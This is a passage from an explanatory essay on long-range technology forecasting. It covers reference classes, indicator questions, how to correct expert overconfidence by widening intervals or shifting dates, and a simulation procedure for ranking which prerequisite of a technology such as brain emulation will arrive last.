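Where there's no trend, a reference class of similar projects can help. The closest large body of tests comes from medicine and psychology. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies, the experts were better in 8, and there was no difference in the rest. But those studies concerned things like college grades, throat infections and job turnover, where outcomes arrive within a few years at most and thousands of similar cases exist.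 They don't show that a reference class can date a breakthrough 40 years away, and Sandberg doubts that anyone can identify the right class for the interpretation of brain scans in time. A project's own history is still worth checking. By 2016, ITER's official date had slipped by nine years over a ten-year period, which was good reason to doubt the new date of 2025.

The last remedy is to find short-range questions whose answers would change the long-range forecast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance, or 18% if AI first outperformed human researchers on projects lasting a month. That milestone is therefore worth watching, but the study measured only how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether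 their new forecasts would be more accurate.

A good question also needs an uncertain answer. Suppose one forecaster holds both of those figures and gives the milestone a 25% chance. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate from 8% to 4.7% if the milestone isn't reached, so either answer is informative. If they give it only a 5% chance, a "no" lowers the estimate to 7.5%, and they will probably learn very little. For brain emulation, a useful question might be whether anyone will predict a neuron's behaviour from preserved tissue by 2032, because a success would bring forward the expected date of the prerequisite that looks most likely to come last.

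### What overconfidence does to a ranking

A record of past errors can also correct the ranking of prerequisites, if it shows how often experts' intervals contained the truth. Suppose, for illustration, that their 90% intervals have contained the truth only half the time.

On a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre, and a 50% interval extends 0.674. If the stated 90% intervals behave like 50% intervals, their width is right for a curve with a larger standard deviation $\sigma'$:

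$$1.645\,\sigma = 0.674\,\sigma' \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma' \approx 2.44\,\sigma$$

Suppose two prerequisites are forecast 20 years apart, each with a stated standard deviation of 10 years. The ranking formula gives the later prerequisite a 92% chance of being the bottleneck. The correction raises each standard deviation to 24.4 years, so the gap divided by the combined standard deviation falls from 1.41 to $20/34.5 = 0.58$, and the chance falls to 72%. The expected date of the technology moves from six months after the later forecast date to six years after it.

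| Share of 90% intervals that contained the truth | Multiply σ by | Chance that the later forecast comes last |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 92% |
| 70% | 1.6 | 81% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 72% |
| 30% | 4.3 | 63% |

The correction assumes that experts will be as overconfident in their new forecasts as they were in their old ones. This is most plausible when similar experts forecast similar technology equally far ahead. A record of three-year forecasts about software is weak evidence about the reliability of 40-year forecasts about neuroscience. Small samples also make the correction imprecise. If 10 of 20 past intervals contained the truth, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the right multiplier could be from 1.5 to 4.7.

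It also assumes that the misses were independent errors, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the experts judged their uncertainty correctly but centred every interval 16 years too early. Half of the true dates would then fall after the end of the interval and almost none before it, so the hit rate would again be 50%. The intervals would need to move later without becoming wider, and the chance that the later forecast comes last would stay at 92%. A forecaster should therefore check whether past misses were all in one direction before widening the intervals.

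### A procedure for a set of expert dates

A reader who has expert dates for the parts of a technology can turn them into a ranking in six steps.

1. **List the prerequisites.** Work backwards from the finished technology, and define each prerequisite clearly enough that two observers would agree on whether it had arrived. Get every date with the same wording, or ask for both a year and a probability.
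2. **Widen the intervals.** Use the hit rate from the most similar past forecasts. If the misses were mostly in one direction, move the dates as well. Without any record, try multipliers of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.
3. **Add an "other" entry.** Give it a probability of existing and a date. Kahneman and Klein recommend a *premortem* for finding what a plan has overlooked. Everyone imagines that the project has failed and takes two minutes to write down why. Any reason that isn't on the list is a candidate for it.
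4. **Simulate.** In each run, draw a date for every prerequisite, decide at random whether "other" exists, and record what came last. Draw one delay that applies to every entry if past errors had a shared part.
5. **Report a shortlist with probabilities.** Include enough candidates to cover perhaps 70% or 80% of the runs.
6. **Repeat under rival assumptions.** Show the results side by side, because an average would hide which assumption matters.

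In a hypothetical example, experts expect prerequisites A, B and C in 2060, 2050 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. There's a 30% chance that the list omits a prerequisite, which would be expected in 2060 with the same standard deviation. The second and third columns give competing explanations for the same track record, in which half of the experts' 90% intervals didn't contain the actual date.

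| | Dates as stated, no "other" entry | All intervals 2.4 times wider | All dates 16 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comes last | 69% | 44% | 61% |
| B comes last | 21% | 26% | 18% |
| C comes last | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| "Other" comes last | | 10% | 13% |
| Technology exists by 2060 | 39% | 20% | under 1% |

A is the most likely bottleneck in every column, and either A or B is the bottleneck in at least 70% of cases. The chance that the technology exists by 2060 varies far more across columns. A funder could reasonably start with A under any of these assumptions, but anyone who needs the date would first have to find out whether the old forecasts were too early or too late.

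Very wide intervals can include dates that have already passed. In the second column, more than a fifth of the probability for C falls before October 2026, though C hasn't arrived. The simulation should either discard those draws and draw again, which makes C slightly more likely to come last, or model the logarithm of the waiting time, which can't produce a date in the past.
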